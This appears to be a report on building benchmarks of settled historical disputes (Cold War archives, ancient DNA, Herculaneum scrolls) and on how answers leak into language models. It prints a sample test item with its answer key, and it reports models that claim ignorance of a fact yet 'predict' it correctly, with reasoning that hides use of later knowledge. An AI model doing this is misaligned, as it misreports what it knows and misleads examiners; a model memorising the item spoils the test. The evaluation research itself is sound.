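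The cables are less clear about Ethel. In November 1944, the Soviet intelligence station in New York told Moscow that she knew about her husband's work, but that because of her delicate health she "does not work". Some historians take "work" to mean espionage, which would mean she knew about the spying but took no active part. Others point to different evidence that she helped with recruitment. "Was Julius Rosenberg a Soviet agent?" is therefore a fair test question, but "Were the Rosenbergs guilty?" combines his case with hers and requires a legal judgment that the cables can't supply.

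### Releases since mid-2025

Most of the recent releases add detail to what historians already knew. Many come from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that obtains and publishes government records. In December 2026 it posted papers of Strobe Talbott, who helped run American policy towards Russia in the 1990s. The Archive's *Strobe Talbott* (2026) describes them as some of the most vivid records an American official ever made, but does not present them as settling a dispute. Historians still argue over how NATO's expansion, in which Talbott was closely involved, affected relations with Russia. But the Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) had already included records of Yeltsin complaining that expansion would divide Europe again, so a model could have learned the main point from those records.

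Newly opened files from George W. Bush's presidency are similar. Radchenko (2026), in *Amid ongoing declassification we learn more about Putin, and US-Russia relations*, presents them as adding to what we know about Putin. The magazine Al Majalla has translated the records of three meetings between Bush and Putin. Its headline for the last one, held in 2008, mentions agreement against Iran and disagreement over Ukraine and NATO (*اللقاء الأخير بين بوتين وبوش*). Putin had publicly objected to Ukraine joining NATO that same year.

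The National Security Archive's *Transforming the Mission* (August 2026) documents how the Soviet military moved to a defensive posture under Mikhail Gorbachev. He asked the Politburo how the West could believe in a defensive doctrine "when all this hangs over them". The publication gives a better view of arguments inside the Kremlin, but Gorbachev had already publicly announced large troop cuts in 1988.

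The US government also released tens of thousands of pages on President Kennedy's assassination in March 2025, and more than 230,000 pages on Martin Luther King's that July. Historians who searched the Kennedy files in the first weeks found new details about CIA operations, but nothing that overturned the official finding that Lee Harvey Oswald fired the shots. Early reports on the King files were similar.

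Some finds relate to a famous dispute but don't help settle it. People have argued for decades about whether Washington knew of the attack on Pearl Harbor in advance. Wexler (2026), in *A Nine-Word Telegram Reporting the Pearl Harbor Attack Has Been Discovered*, describes a lost message that reached Washington at 3:38 p.m. on 7 December 1941. The telegram arrived about two hours after the attack began, so it isn't evidence of what anyone knew beforehand.

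Vasily Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, copied secret documents and took them to Britain in 1992, and one file from them has raised a new dispute. In a June 2026 report, *The KGB's Man At State, Or A Double Agent?*, Eckel asks whether the KGB succeeded in recruiting Frederick Flott, an American diplomat who also worked for the CIA. Researchers could record a model's answer now, in case a later release settles the matter.

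### A complete item from the Cuba files

The best candidate for a test item comes from the National Security Archive's *The CIA's Covert Playbook in Cuba*, published on 17 November 2026. In 1963 the CIA began AMTRUNK, an operation to persuade Cuban officers and officials to overthrow Fidel Castro. After almost three years, the task force in charge concluded that Cuban intelligence "controlled or monitored" virtually all of the operation's Cuban recruits.

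| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | In 1963 the CIA began recruiting Cuban officers and officials for AMTRUNK, an operation to overthrow Fidel Castro. What did the task force running it finally conclude about these recruits? |
| Possible answers | (a) Cuban intelligence controlled or monitored nearly all of them. (b) It controlled or monitored some, but not nearly all. (c) It controlled or monitored none. (d) The task force reached no conclusion. |
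| Question date | 16 November 2026, or the day before the conclusion first became public, if that was earlier |
| Permitted sources | A fixed set of works published by the question date, including the US Senate's 1975 report on CIA assassination plots, memoirs, defectors' accounts and histories of Cuban intelligence |
| Withheld sources | The CIA's later reports on AMTRUNK, the November 2026 posting, and anything that reveals their findings |
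| Resolution | The answer that matches the task force's final written assessment, which is (a) |

The model would assign a probability to each answer. It could use the claim of a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987 that most of the CIA's Cuban recruits had really been working for Havana. Its probabilities should account for how likely it is that this was already true in the 1960s and, if so, that the task force had noticed.

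The question is about what the CIA concluded, because its files can establish only that. The task force may have been wrong, and checking its conclusion would require Cuban records. The phrase "virtually all" also doesn't settle the old argument about whether Rolando Cubela, a prominent recruit in the Cuban military, was secretly loyal to Castro, since he could have been an exception.

The item has two weaknesses. Historians don't seem to have argued much about the task force's conclusion, so there is no ready-made set of expert answers to compare with the model's. The CIA's conclusion may also have been public already, since Kennedy assassination researchers have worked with records about AMTRUNK for years. The examiner would have to trace when each document first became available.

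### How many records are available, and what they can answer

The wait for evidence is usually long. The Cuban warheads became public after about thirty years, the Soviet records on Korea after more than forty, and the Katyn order after fifty-two. A US executive order of 2009 set a default of 25 years for declassifying most historically valuable records, but it let agencies keep some secret for longer. Britain has shortened its standard period from 30 years to 20. Some records have a fixed opening date, so researchers can collect predictions in advance.

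The four older cases may also make such releases look more common than they are. They all date from the few years around the end of the Cold War, and the three involving Soviet files depended on Moscow's decision to open its archives. Researchers can't count on another government doing the same.

Columbia University History Lab's *History Lab AI* describes a database of more than five million declassified American records, totaling over 18 million pages. The database includes CIA files from 1941 to 2005, State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, and daily intelligence briefings for presidents from 1946 to 1977. But the presentation also reports that releases fall sharply after the 1960s, publication delays are growing, and top secret cables remain closed.

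Researchers could write thousands of questions from this material, such as when an ambassador first heard of a coup or which official opposed a sale of weapons. A model is less likely to have memorized the answers to such obscure questions. But historians have rarely argued about them, so someone would have to pay experts to answer them under the same conditions as the model.

Files are most useful for establishing who knew about or approved something and when, because officials create records as they report, ask permission and give orders. Explaining why a war happened is harder, because even a complete file may contain only the reasons an official wanted others to believe, as Stalin's message to Gottwald shows. Some governments also left few records of disagreement. Weathersby examined hundreds of Soviet files on Korea and never saw a document that recorded a policy debate.

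## Which disputes have ancient DNA and excavation settled?

Prehistoric migrants left no written records, and poisoners have good reason not to keep any. Bones can fill some of these gaps because they often contain DNA from the dead person and sometimes from whatever infected them. Khan (2026), in *How Ancient DNA Is Rewriting History*, describes this as a new archive for historians. It has given firm answers about who was related to whom, but less certain ones about what language people spoke. Some of the newest results were public long before the final papers appeared.

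### From a bone to an answer

A laboratory usually drills powder from a tooth or a dense bone, then extracts and sequences the surviving DNA. Much of that DNA comes from soil microbes, and some may come from people who handled the bone, so researchers have to check that the DNA they analyze is old. DNA breaks into short pieces after death, and chemical damage near the ends of the pieces makes a sequencing machine read the letter C as T. Pieces without this damage may be modern. If the skeleton is male, researchers can also check the X chromosome. Men normally have only one, so two versions of it in a sample mean that someone else's DNA got in.

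The next step depends on the question. To test kinship, researchers measure how much DNA two people share. To test ancestry, they work out which mixture of earlier populations best accounts for a person's genome. To test for infection, they look for DNA fragments that match a known parasite or bacterium.

Ancient DNA gives its most direct answers on questions of kinship. In 2012 archaeologists dug up a skeleton in Leicester, on the site of the friary where Richard III of England was buried. Two years later Turi King and colleagues compared its mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, with that of two living relatives descended from Richard's sister through women. The skeleton's DNA matched one relative's exactly and differed from the other's by a single letter. Combining this with the skeleton's age, date and wounds, they calculated a probability above 99.999% that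 it was Richard's. The excavation also settled an older dispute about whether Richard's back was deformed. Shakespeare made him a hunchback, and some of the king's modern defenders thought Tudor writers had invented the deformity. The spine has a severe sideways curve, which would have raised one shoulder but not given him a hump.

Tests of kinship need far less interpretation than claims about language, though they too can go wrong, as conflicting results on the German foundling Kaspar Hauser show. DNA does not show what language a person spoke. The linguist Guus Kroonen points out in a newspaper report by 侯 (2026), *日耳曼语与凯尔特语的兴起，写在古DNA里*, that people can take up a new language while their genes stay the same. To link a language to a migration, researchers have to argue that the migrants came from the right place at the right time and that no other group fits as well.

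### How did Indo-European languages reach Europe?

In the late twentieth century, two archaeologists offered the main rival accounts of how Indo-European languages reached Europe. These languages descend from Proto-Indo-European, whose lost sounds Saussure reconstructed.

From 1956 Marija Gimbutas argued that the first speakers of Indo-European languages were herders on the steppe, the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas. These herders buried their dead under mounds called kurgans and, in her account, moved into Europe in several waves between about 4400 and 2800 BCE. Colin Renfrew proposed in 1987 that the languages had arrived thousands of years earlier with the first farmers, who began spreading from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, around 7000 BCE. Farming feeds more people than foraging, so the farmers' descendants could have filled the continent gradually, without an invasion.

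Many linguists preferred the steppe because several branches of the family have related words for wheels and axles, which suggests that the parent language had them too. Wheeled vehicles appeared only around 3500 BCE, so a language with words for their parts could not have broken up several thousand years earlier. Renfrew's supporters replied that the branches might have borrowed these words or formed them separately from the same older roots. In 2003 Russell Gray and Quentin Atkinson applied statistical methods from evolutionary biology to lists of vocabulary and dated the family's first split to between 7,800 and 9,800 years ago, which fits Renfrew's farmers much better than the steppe herders.

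Archaeological evidence couldn't distinguish between the two. New kinds of pots and graves appeared in central Europe after 3000 BCE, but people can copy their neighbors' pots. Many archaeologists had come to distrust mass migration as an explanation for such changes, an attitude Khan sums up as "pots, not people".

The two accounts implied different ancestry for central Europeans of 2500 BCE. If Renfrew was right, and nothing else important had happened since, they should have descended mainly from early farmers and local foragers. If Gimbutas was right, they should have had a large new component of ancestry that matched the people buried in the kurgans.

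Two teams tested this in *Nature* in 2015. Wolfgang Haak and colleagues read nearly 400,000 selected positions in the genomes of 69 Europeans who lived between 8,000 and 3,000 years ago. Morten Allentoft and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 101 people from across Europe and Asia. Both teams found the new component. Haak's team estimated that people buried in Germany with cord-marked pottery, known as Corded Ware, drew about three-quarters of their ancestry from a population like the Yamnaya steppe herders. The Genetic Literacy Project's March 2015 news summary, *Modern European languages traced to waves of migrating ancient Russian herders*, dates the start of this "massive population movement" to around 4,500 years ago.

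The finding was decisive about the migration, but Haak and colleagues claimed only that it supported a steppe origin for at least some of Europe's Indo-European languages. Their caution was justified, because people can have steppe ancestry without speaking an Indo-European language. In 2019 Iñigo Olalde and colleagues reported that newcomers with steppe ancestry had replaced about 40% of Iberia's earlier ancestry by around 2000 BCE. Basques also have steppe ancestry, but their language isn't Indo-European. The 2015 results did remove the main objection to Gimbutas, that no such mass movement had taken place, and Renfrew acknowledged in a 2017 lecture that DNA had vindicated her on the migration.

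Two parts of the dispute remain open, the first being which migrants brought which languages. The preprint *Ancient genomics support deep divergence between Eastern and Western Mediterranean Indo-European languages* treats the link between steppe ancestry and the spread of Indo-European languages as widely accepted. But several populations with steppe ancestry lived in Europe at the same time, and it is harder to say which of them spoke the ancestor of Greek or of Latin.

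The other question is where the Indo-European language family began before it reached the steppe. Heggarty, Anderson and colleagues (2023) built a family tree, using 52 written languages from earlier periods to fix its dates, and put the first split at about 8,100 years ago, which is too early for the Yamnaya. They proposed that the family started south of the Caucasus and that one branch later moved north to the steppe and on into Europe. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues argued in 2025 for a homeland north of the Caucasus. They found that people who lived between the mountains and the lower Volga were ancestors of both the Yamnaya and some Bronze Age inhabitants of central Anatolia, where people spoke Hittite.

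"Where did Indo-European come from?" would therefore be a bad test question even now. A good question for a vintage model whose training text stops before 2015 would be "Did people with mostly steppe ancestry live in central Germany by 2500 BCE?" Experts of the time also left many written opinions, although few gave probabilities.

### What killed Francesco de' Medici?

Francesco I de' Medici, grand duke of Tuscany, died of a high fever in October 1587. His doctors diagnosed malaria, but it was soon rumored that his brother and successor, Ferdinando, had poisoned him. The case closely resembles that of the imaginary King Osric. In June 2026, a team from the universities of Pisa and Yale announced a result from the bones.

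The team took DNA from three of Francesco's ribs and from one rib of another brother, Giovanni, a cardinal who died at 19 in 1562 after a journey along the Tuscan coast. *古DNA破解美第奇家族谋杀之谜* (王, 2026) reports that they compared it with nine ancient samples already known to contain malaria. Francesco's ribs held mitochondrial DNA from two malaria parasites, *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes the deadliest form of the disease, and *Plasmodium malariae*. Giovanni's rib held *P. falciparum* with two mutations that nobody had seen before. Archeologia Viva's *I Medici e la malaria* (2026) calls the evidence decisive.

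How much ancient DNA can settle depends on the question. Killgrove (2026), in *Ancient-DNA analysis solves 500-year-old mystery of what killed 2 Medici brothers*, reports that the analysis confirmed that the brothers had malaria when they died, which is a narrower finding than the headline claims. The title of Nield (2026), *Ancient DNA Finally Solves a 16th-Century Murder Mystery*, also goes further than the DNA evidence, because having malaria does not rule out arsenic poisoning. In 2006, Francesco Mari and colleagues reported arsenic in remains of internal organs that they attributed to the grand duke. Other researchers disputed that finding, and parasite DNA cannot show whether the arsenic was real.

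Malaria is still much more likely to have killed Francesco than murder. The doctors who saw his fever diagnosed malaria, and 439 years later his ribs turned out to contain the most dangerous malaria parasite. The rumor of murder never had comparable support. But an examiner should ask "Will a published study recover malaria DNA from Francesco's bones?" and not whether he was murdered.

The item would also be easier than its date suggests. In 2010, researchers in Pisa reported proteins from *P. falciparum* in Medici bones, including Francesco's. A model using evidence available at the end of 2025 could have relied on that study and would have needed only to judge whether DNA was likely to have survived as well.

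### Did the Danes of the Viking Age descend from earlier Danes?

Two papers in *Nature*, which 侯 dates to 28 October and 4 November 2026, use the same collection of genomes to study the Germanic and Celtic languages. The geneticist Hugh McColl is first author of both, jointly with Kroonen on the Celtic one. The fullest account of the methods is Anthropology.net's *Danish Viking Ancestry Traced to a Migration Before 1250 BP* (2026). The team sequenced the genomes of 712 ancient people and combined them with published genomes, for a total of 4,587 spanning about 5,000 years.

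Their method relies on stretches of chromosome that two people share because both inherited them from the same ancestor. Each generation breaks these stretches up, so long ones indicate a recent common ancestor and short ones a distant one. For some of the genomes, sequencing had read only about one position in ten, so the team filled in the rest statistically, using present-day genomes as a guide. They then built a profile of each person from how much DNA that person shared with each of 386 genetic clusters, and looked for the blend of earlier groups' profiles that came closest to it. This can link a Viking Age Dane to an Iron Age population even if the two share few stretches directly.

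For Denmark and southern Sweden, the new genomes contradict the usual view that Viking Age Danes and Swedes descended from people who had lived in southern Scandinavia since the Bronze Age. On the Danish islands, the local ancestry that was widespread from about 250 BCE to 350 CE had almost vanished by 700 CE, roughly a century before the Viking Age. The genomes of most later islanders fit best with descent from an Iron Age population from northern Germany or the south of Jutland, the peninsula Denmark and Germany now share.

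The summary of Universiteit Leiden's *Oeroud DNA onthult een nieuw verhaal over Europese talen en Vikingen* (2026) traces the Vikings to northern Germany, but part of southern Jutland is in Denmark, so someone who answered "from elsewhere in Denmark" might not be wrong. The same region supplied most of the Scandinavian-related ancestry of the Anglo-Saxons, which helps explain the links between Vikings and Anglo-Saxons reported in *Ancient DNA Reveals a Medieval Migration That Shaped the Viking World* (2026).

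The population change seems well established, but its speed is less clear because many people in the critical centuries cremated their dead, which destroys DNA. Geneticists can compare islanders from before and after the change but have few genomes from the period between. This evidence could not resolve a test item asking whether the newcomers arrived within a single generation.

The same paper proposes, more boldly, that a population from the northeastern Baltic region reached Sweden by about 2050 BCE and brought the earliest form of Germanic, some 800 years after the Corded Ware groups usually credited with bringing it. The argument combines genes with loanwords. Between about 1250 and 500 BCE, early Germanic borrowed words from Celtic to its south and lent words to the ancestors of Finnish and Saami to its east. Of three genetic clusters in early Scandinavia, only this eastern one reached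 both areas of contact. The linguist Paul Heggarty, who was not on the team, said the conclusion was valuable and more specific than linguistics alone could have produced. The conclusion about language is still an inference, and nobody has yet sequenced a genome from the area between Finland and northeastern Sweden where the team thinks the population came from.

### Where did the Celtic languages come from?

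Celtic languages once stretched from Iberia to the Balkans. One school, associated with Barry Cunliffe and John Koch, places their origin on the Atlantic coast, near where people speak them today. An older school places it in central Europe, and Patrick Sims-Williams suggested in 2020 that it lay between the two, in France. Rodway still considered the question open in *How Celtic languages spread across Britain and Ireland* (January 2026) and stressed that only fragments of early evidence survive.

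The second *Nature* paper compares four models of the spread. Movements within Europe after the steppe migration are hard to trace because by then almost everyone had similar ancestors. The team therefore tracked ancestry from the first farmers. People with steppe ancestry had children with different local farmers in each region where they settled, so the farmer portion of a genome shows roughly where a person's ancestors had lived.

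Ancient DNA revealed three large movements of people between about 2450 and 850 BCE. In England, ancestry linked to the early farmers of Iberia and France overtook local ancestry between 1850 and 1250 BCE. Ancestry linked to Bronze Age Hungary and Serbia then began to rise and was widespread by 650 BCE. The team associates this last movement with the Urnfield culture of central Europe, whose people cremated their dead and put the ashes in urns. They compared all three movements with linguists' published dates for when Proto-Celtic, the ancestor of the Celtic languages, formed and when the branches that include Welsh and Irish later split. Only the last movement fit most of the estimates.

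McColl, Kroonen and colleagues call it the "most parsimonious" carrier of Celtic, meaning the one that requires the fewest extra assumptions. That ranks it against other explanations, but some of the coverage is much firmer, such as Leiden's summary, which states without qualification that Celtic arose in central Europe.

There are good reasons to stay with the weaker claim. The eastern ancestry decreases towards the west, and older ancestry still dominated in Iron Age England. The archaeologist Tom Booth said that the change in Britain was fairly limited, and tiny in Scotland, where people also spoke Celtic. Cremation has removed much of the evidence here as well, and Ancient Origins' *Celtic Origins* lists this gap and the movement along the Atlantic among the reasons alternatives survive. The argument also depends heavily on the linguistic dates. If linguists dated Proto-Celtic a few centuries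 earlier, one of the earlier movements might fit better.

*Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins* (Gutenkunst, 2026) concerns a much older period but describes a more general problem. Comparing models shows only which is best among those the researchers tried. Gutenkunst recommends setting aside one feature of the data and testing whether the chosen model can predict it. The linguistic dates partly provide such a test for the Celtic study, since they didn't come from the genomes, but the team used them to choose the model.

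*Ancient DNA connects large-scale migration with the spread of Slavs* (Gretzinger, Biermann and colleagues) also links a language family to a migration, but Byzantine writers were describing Slavs by the sixth century CE. No writer described the Urnfield people, so the fair question about them is one we can answer from genomes: whether ancestry from around Hungary and Serbia was widespread in England by 650 BCE.

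The results in both *Nature* papers had appeared earlier in preprints. The team posted a preprint of the Germanic results in March 2024, and a year later Archaeology's *Genetic Evidence Helps Reveal Origins and Spread of Celtic Languages* (2025) reported the Celtic results from another preprint. The question date for each paper would have to come before its preprint.

### Who wrote the scrolls from Herculaneum?

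Text that nobody has read cannot leak in this way. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE buried a villa at Herculaneum and turned its library to charcoal. Diggers found hundreds of scrolls there in the 1750s, and early attempts to unroll them destroyed many. Researchers can now scan a closed scroll with X-rays, trace its layers on a computer, and use machine learning to find the ink. The Vesuvius Challenge, a prize contest that began in 2023, has paid for much of the progress.

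Greek scrolls often have their title at the end, the innermost part of the roll, so scholars may read several columns and record a guess about the author before they learn who wrote the work. In February 2024 the contest awarded its main prize for more than 2,000 characters from one scroll, with remarks on pleasure, music and food. Papyrologists suggested that the author was Philodemus, an Epicurean philosopher whose school held that pleasure is the goal of life. In May 2025 two teams found that a different scroll, which belongs to Oxford's Bodleian Library, is titled *On Vices* and is by Philodemus.

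Philodemus was an easy guess because he wrote most of the works that scholars have identified from the villa. A model that named him every time would score well without reading the text. A better item would require the model to identify which of his works a scroll contains, or to pick out the scrolls by someone else when given several columns.

Questions about what a text says avoid the problem, but their answers establish only what an ancient author wrote. In 2024 Graziano Ranocchia announced that newly legible parts of Philodemus's history of Plato's school put Plato's grave in a garden near the school's shrine to the Muses. Philodemus was writing some three centuries after Plato died, so an examiner could ask where he placed the grave but not where it actually was.

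| Question | When the evidence became public | Type of question | Live hypotheses | How decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Leicester skeleton Richard III? | 2012–2014 | Kinship | Two | Nearly certain |
| Did steppe herders bring Indo-European languages to Europe? | 2015 | Ancestry, then language | Two main ones | Decisive on migration, strong on most languages |
| Did malaria kill Francesco de' Medici? | 2026, with protein evidence in 2010 | Infection, then cause of death | Two | Decisive on infection, strong on cause |
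| Did the Danish islanders' ancestry change before the Viking Age? | 2026, with a preprint in 2024 | Ancestry | Two | Strong on the change, weak on its speed |
| Where did Celtic spread from? | 2026, with a preprint in 2025 | Language, inferred from ancestry | Four tested | Suggestive |
| Who wrote the Bodleian's scroll? | 2025 | Authorship | Many, with one clear favorite | Decisive |

In some of these cases, the evidence confirmed the most common opinion. Francesco's doctors had said malaria, and anyone who knew the library would have said Philodemus, so a model could get both right by repeating what most people thought. The common opinion about the Danish islands was wrong. A model that had doubted it before March 2024, and had given good reasons, would have given more evidence of good judgment than a model that got the other two right.

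## How can a model already know the answer?

A model that doubted the common view of the Danish islands would deserve credit only if it hadn't read about the genomes. Contamination is any way the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches a model before the test. Most research on contamination concerns pastcasting, but the answers to historical disputes can reach a model in the same ways.

### Training data from after the cutoff

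Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that a model may be out of date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) advise examiners not to treat it as a guarantee that the model knows nothing later. They asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, a date that wasn't made public until 8 November. They concede that this doesn't prove later information leaked into the training data, because newspapers were discussing a November visit in October and the model may have guessed the day. Still, the model's initial denial that there was any record of a meeting was a poor guide to what it could produce.

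A model's knowledge can also run out before its stated cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. GPT-5's knowledge ran out at its stated cutoff. The Llama result is only weak evidence that a model won't know about a historical discovery made shortly before its cutoff. Thousands of articles report the discovery of a king's skeleton, while few documents mention a particular month's share price, so a model may learn about the skeleton and not the price.

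Asking a model for its own cutoff is no better. One version of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer states no cutoff, gives September 2023 when asked. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models on dated events, puts that version's cutoff at July 2024.

A stated cutoff may also cover only the main stage of training. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, note that the main training text for Meta's Llama 2 ended in September 2022, but the data for fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, ran to July 2023. A company can add even later news through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of each conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a system prompt reportedly used in Anthropic's Claude app that included the news that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff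 was November 2024. Companies are unlikely to put new evidence about a medieval king in a system prompt, so fine-tuning is the greater risk for historical questions.

The release date is a safer limit than the cutoff, because most developers don't change a version of a model after releasing it.

### Web pages that change after their date

A model that can search the web may find the answer even if its training data doesn't contain it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 resolved forecasting questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything from after the day each question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after that day, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer.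 With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

The later information got through in several ways:

- **Updates:** A page tracking North Korean missiles dated from 2017 but listed launches through 2023.
- **Sidebars:** A 2016 article had a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates:** A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
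- **Omissions:** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would break out by 2024.

Pages found for older questions were more likely to contain later information, probably because they had had longer to change. About 46% of the pages for 2021 questions did, compared with 27% for 2025 questions. An encyclopedia article on Francesco de' Medici could leak the answer in the same way if an editor has added the malaria DNA evidence since June 2026.

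El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped. They took 93 yes-or-no questions for which the search had turned up the answer and had a model forecast each one using different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages that had no leaks, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages containing major clues or the answer. This shows that the model used the leaked information, though the test was close to a worst case because they had chosen questions with leaks.

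Removing the leaky pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because later events can also affect how a search engine ranks the remaining pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Similarly, a search about King Osric could rank the ambassador's letter first because hundreds of later articles cite it, and the model would then see which source turned out to matter.

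### News before the paper

Discoveries often become public in stages. The University of Leicester announced in February 2013 that its skeleton was Richard III's, 22 months before King and colleagues published their full analysis. The Danish results appeared as a preprint more than two years before the *Nature* paper. A conference talk may come even earlier, and a local newspaper may report that researchers have opened a tomb. That report would suggest that a finding was coming, though it wouldn't reveal what they found.

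Drug trials raise the same difficulty. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict trials that began after their cutoffs, but companies may have announced some of those trials beforehand. The researchers repeated their analysis excluding trials from the first year after each cutoff, and the result held. Paleka and colleagues suggest a margin of a few months for forecasting questions, which would be far too short for ancient DNA.

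### Clues in the question

Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the answer is already known in 2035, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Real test questions can have the same flaw. In 2021 a forecaster might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who saw the question in a 2025 test of settled questions could work out that the answer was no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be worked out this way.

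The Osric item has the same flaw because it could only resolve to fever. A model that recognizes that the test is made of settled disputes can answer "fever" without reading the sources. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the examiner could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test, a standard that few questions about causes of death would meet.

The choice of an obscure subject is also a clue. Many minor rulers died in disputed circumstances, and the most likely reason for an examiner to pick Osric is that someone has tested his remains. The question's wording can reveal more, for instance by naming a disease that no chronicler mentioned. A language model wrote one set of forecasting questions from news articles, and one of them was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask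 beforehand.

To see how far such clues go, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from that set without giving it any evidence. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two public forecasting sites, it was right 55% and 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The answer seems much harder to guess from questions that people wrote before the outcome. Examiners should therefore take their wording from historians who argued about the dispute before the discovery, rather than from the laboratory's press release. They could also include disputes that remain open, so that a model can infer less from the fact that it is being asked about a dispute.

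### Why telling a model to forget fails

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything after the question date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before every model's cutoff, so all the models could have learned the answers. The other 276 had resolved after every model's cutoff, so none could. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups.

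The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. The instruction removed 48% of the difference in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. The paper suggests that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, well-known cases such as Katyn or Richard III would be hard to use in these tests.

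Having the models reason step by step didn't close the gap. Three models trained specifically for reasoning still scored 0.097 better on the questions they could have known, compared with 0.067 for the other six. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning those three wrote didn't refer to anything after the date, so an examiner reading it for signs of cheating would have found almost none.

Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but the later questions may still have been harder for the models. The people answered within two weeks of each question's opening, while the models were instructed to reason from January 2023 every time, so the later questions required them to look at least two years ahead. This could explain some of the remaining gap.

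Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 provide better evidence, because they fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but within the period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions whose answers couldn't have been in either model's training data. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

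Telling a model to answer as if from a past date fails because it changes what the model writes without removing what it learned. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. In one case it wrote that it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" $55.51, the correct choice out of four.

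To obey fully, a model would have to know when each thing it learned became public. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't judge this reliably. The model would also have to ignore everything that followed from the forbidden fact. According to *ViAdminShift* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that, for models that didn't reason step by step, setting an earlier cutoff in the prompt suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases. A model told to forget Osric's genome might never mention it but still distrust the chronicle because every recent book does.

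Hiding names doesn't work well either. Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from transcripts of investor calls, and GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies. A king who fell ill after a banquet in 1487 and died sixteen days later would be easy to recognize even without his name.

### How much does a small leak help?

A model doesn't need to remember the whole answer for its score to improve a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as something that pulls an honest forecast part of the way towards the truth. If h is the honest probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is the strength of the pull from 0 to 1, the model states

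p = (1 − w)h + wy.

Its error is then (1 − w)(h − y), so its Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest forecast's score. If w is one half, the score falls by 75%. In Osric's case, an honest forecast of 70% for fever would become 85%, and the Brier score would drop from 0.09 to 0.0225.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately putting answers in a model's training documents. They trained two copies of the model on news-style documents about forecasting questions, which were the same except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document stating the outcome per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted the general pattern but overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions.

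Leaks therefore help a model most on questions where its forecast would have been badly wrong without them. In historical tests, those are the disputes in which the common opinion was mistaken, such as the one about the Danish islands.

### Remembering or forecasting?

Siu and colleagues tried to separate memory from judgment. They asked six open models which proteins would enter a first clinical trial as drug targets for a given disease in a given year between 2021 and 2026. Each real target came with ten decoys, proteins that researchers had already tried against related diseases. The score was the chance that a model ranked a real target above a decoy, so guessing would give 0.5.

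The models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 when given no supporting evidence. If they had been remembering the trials, they should have done clearly worse on trials from after their cutoffs, but their scores fell by only 0.007 on average, and the data rule out a drop much larger than 0.035. Most of their success therefore seems to have come from judging what was plausible. That judgment wasn't impressive, since counting each protein's past trials for related diseases scored 0.754.

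The researchers then supplied evidence from a biomedical database. A version from before each decision helped little. The newest version raised scores to as high as 0.94, but for most of the real targets it included a record of the very trial the model was supposed to predict. In this study, the supplied evidence contaminated the results far more than the models' memories did.

Famous historical disputes may well be different, because a model's training text will include many accounts of Richard III's skeleton but little about a particular protein's first trial for a particular disease. The study also tested only models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they gave one-word answers without reasoning.

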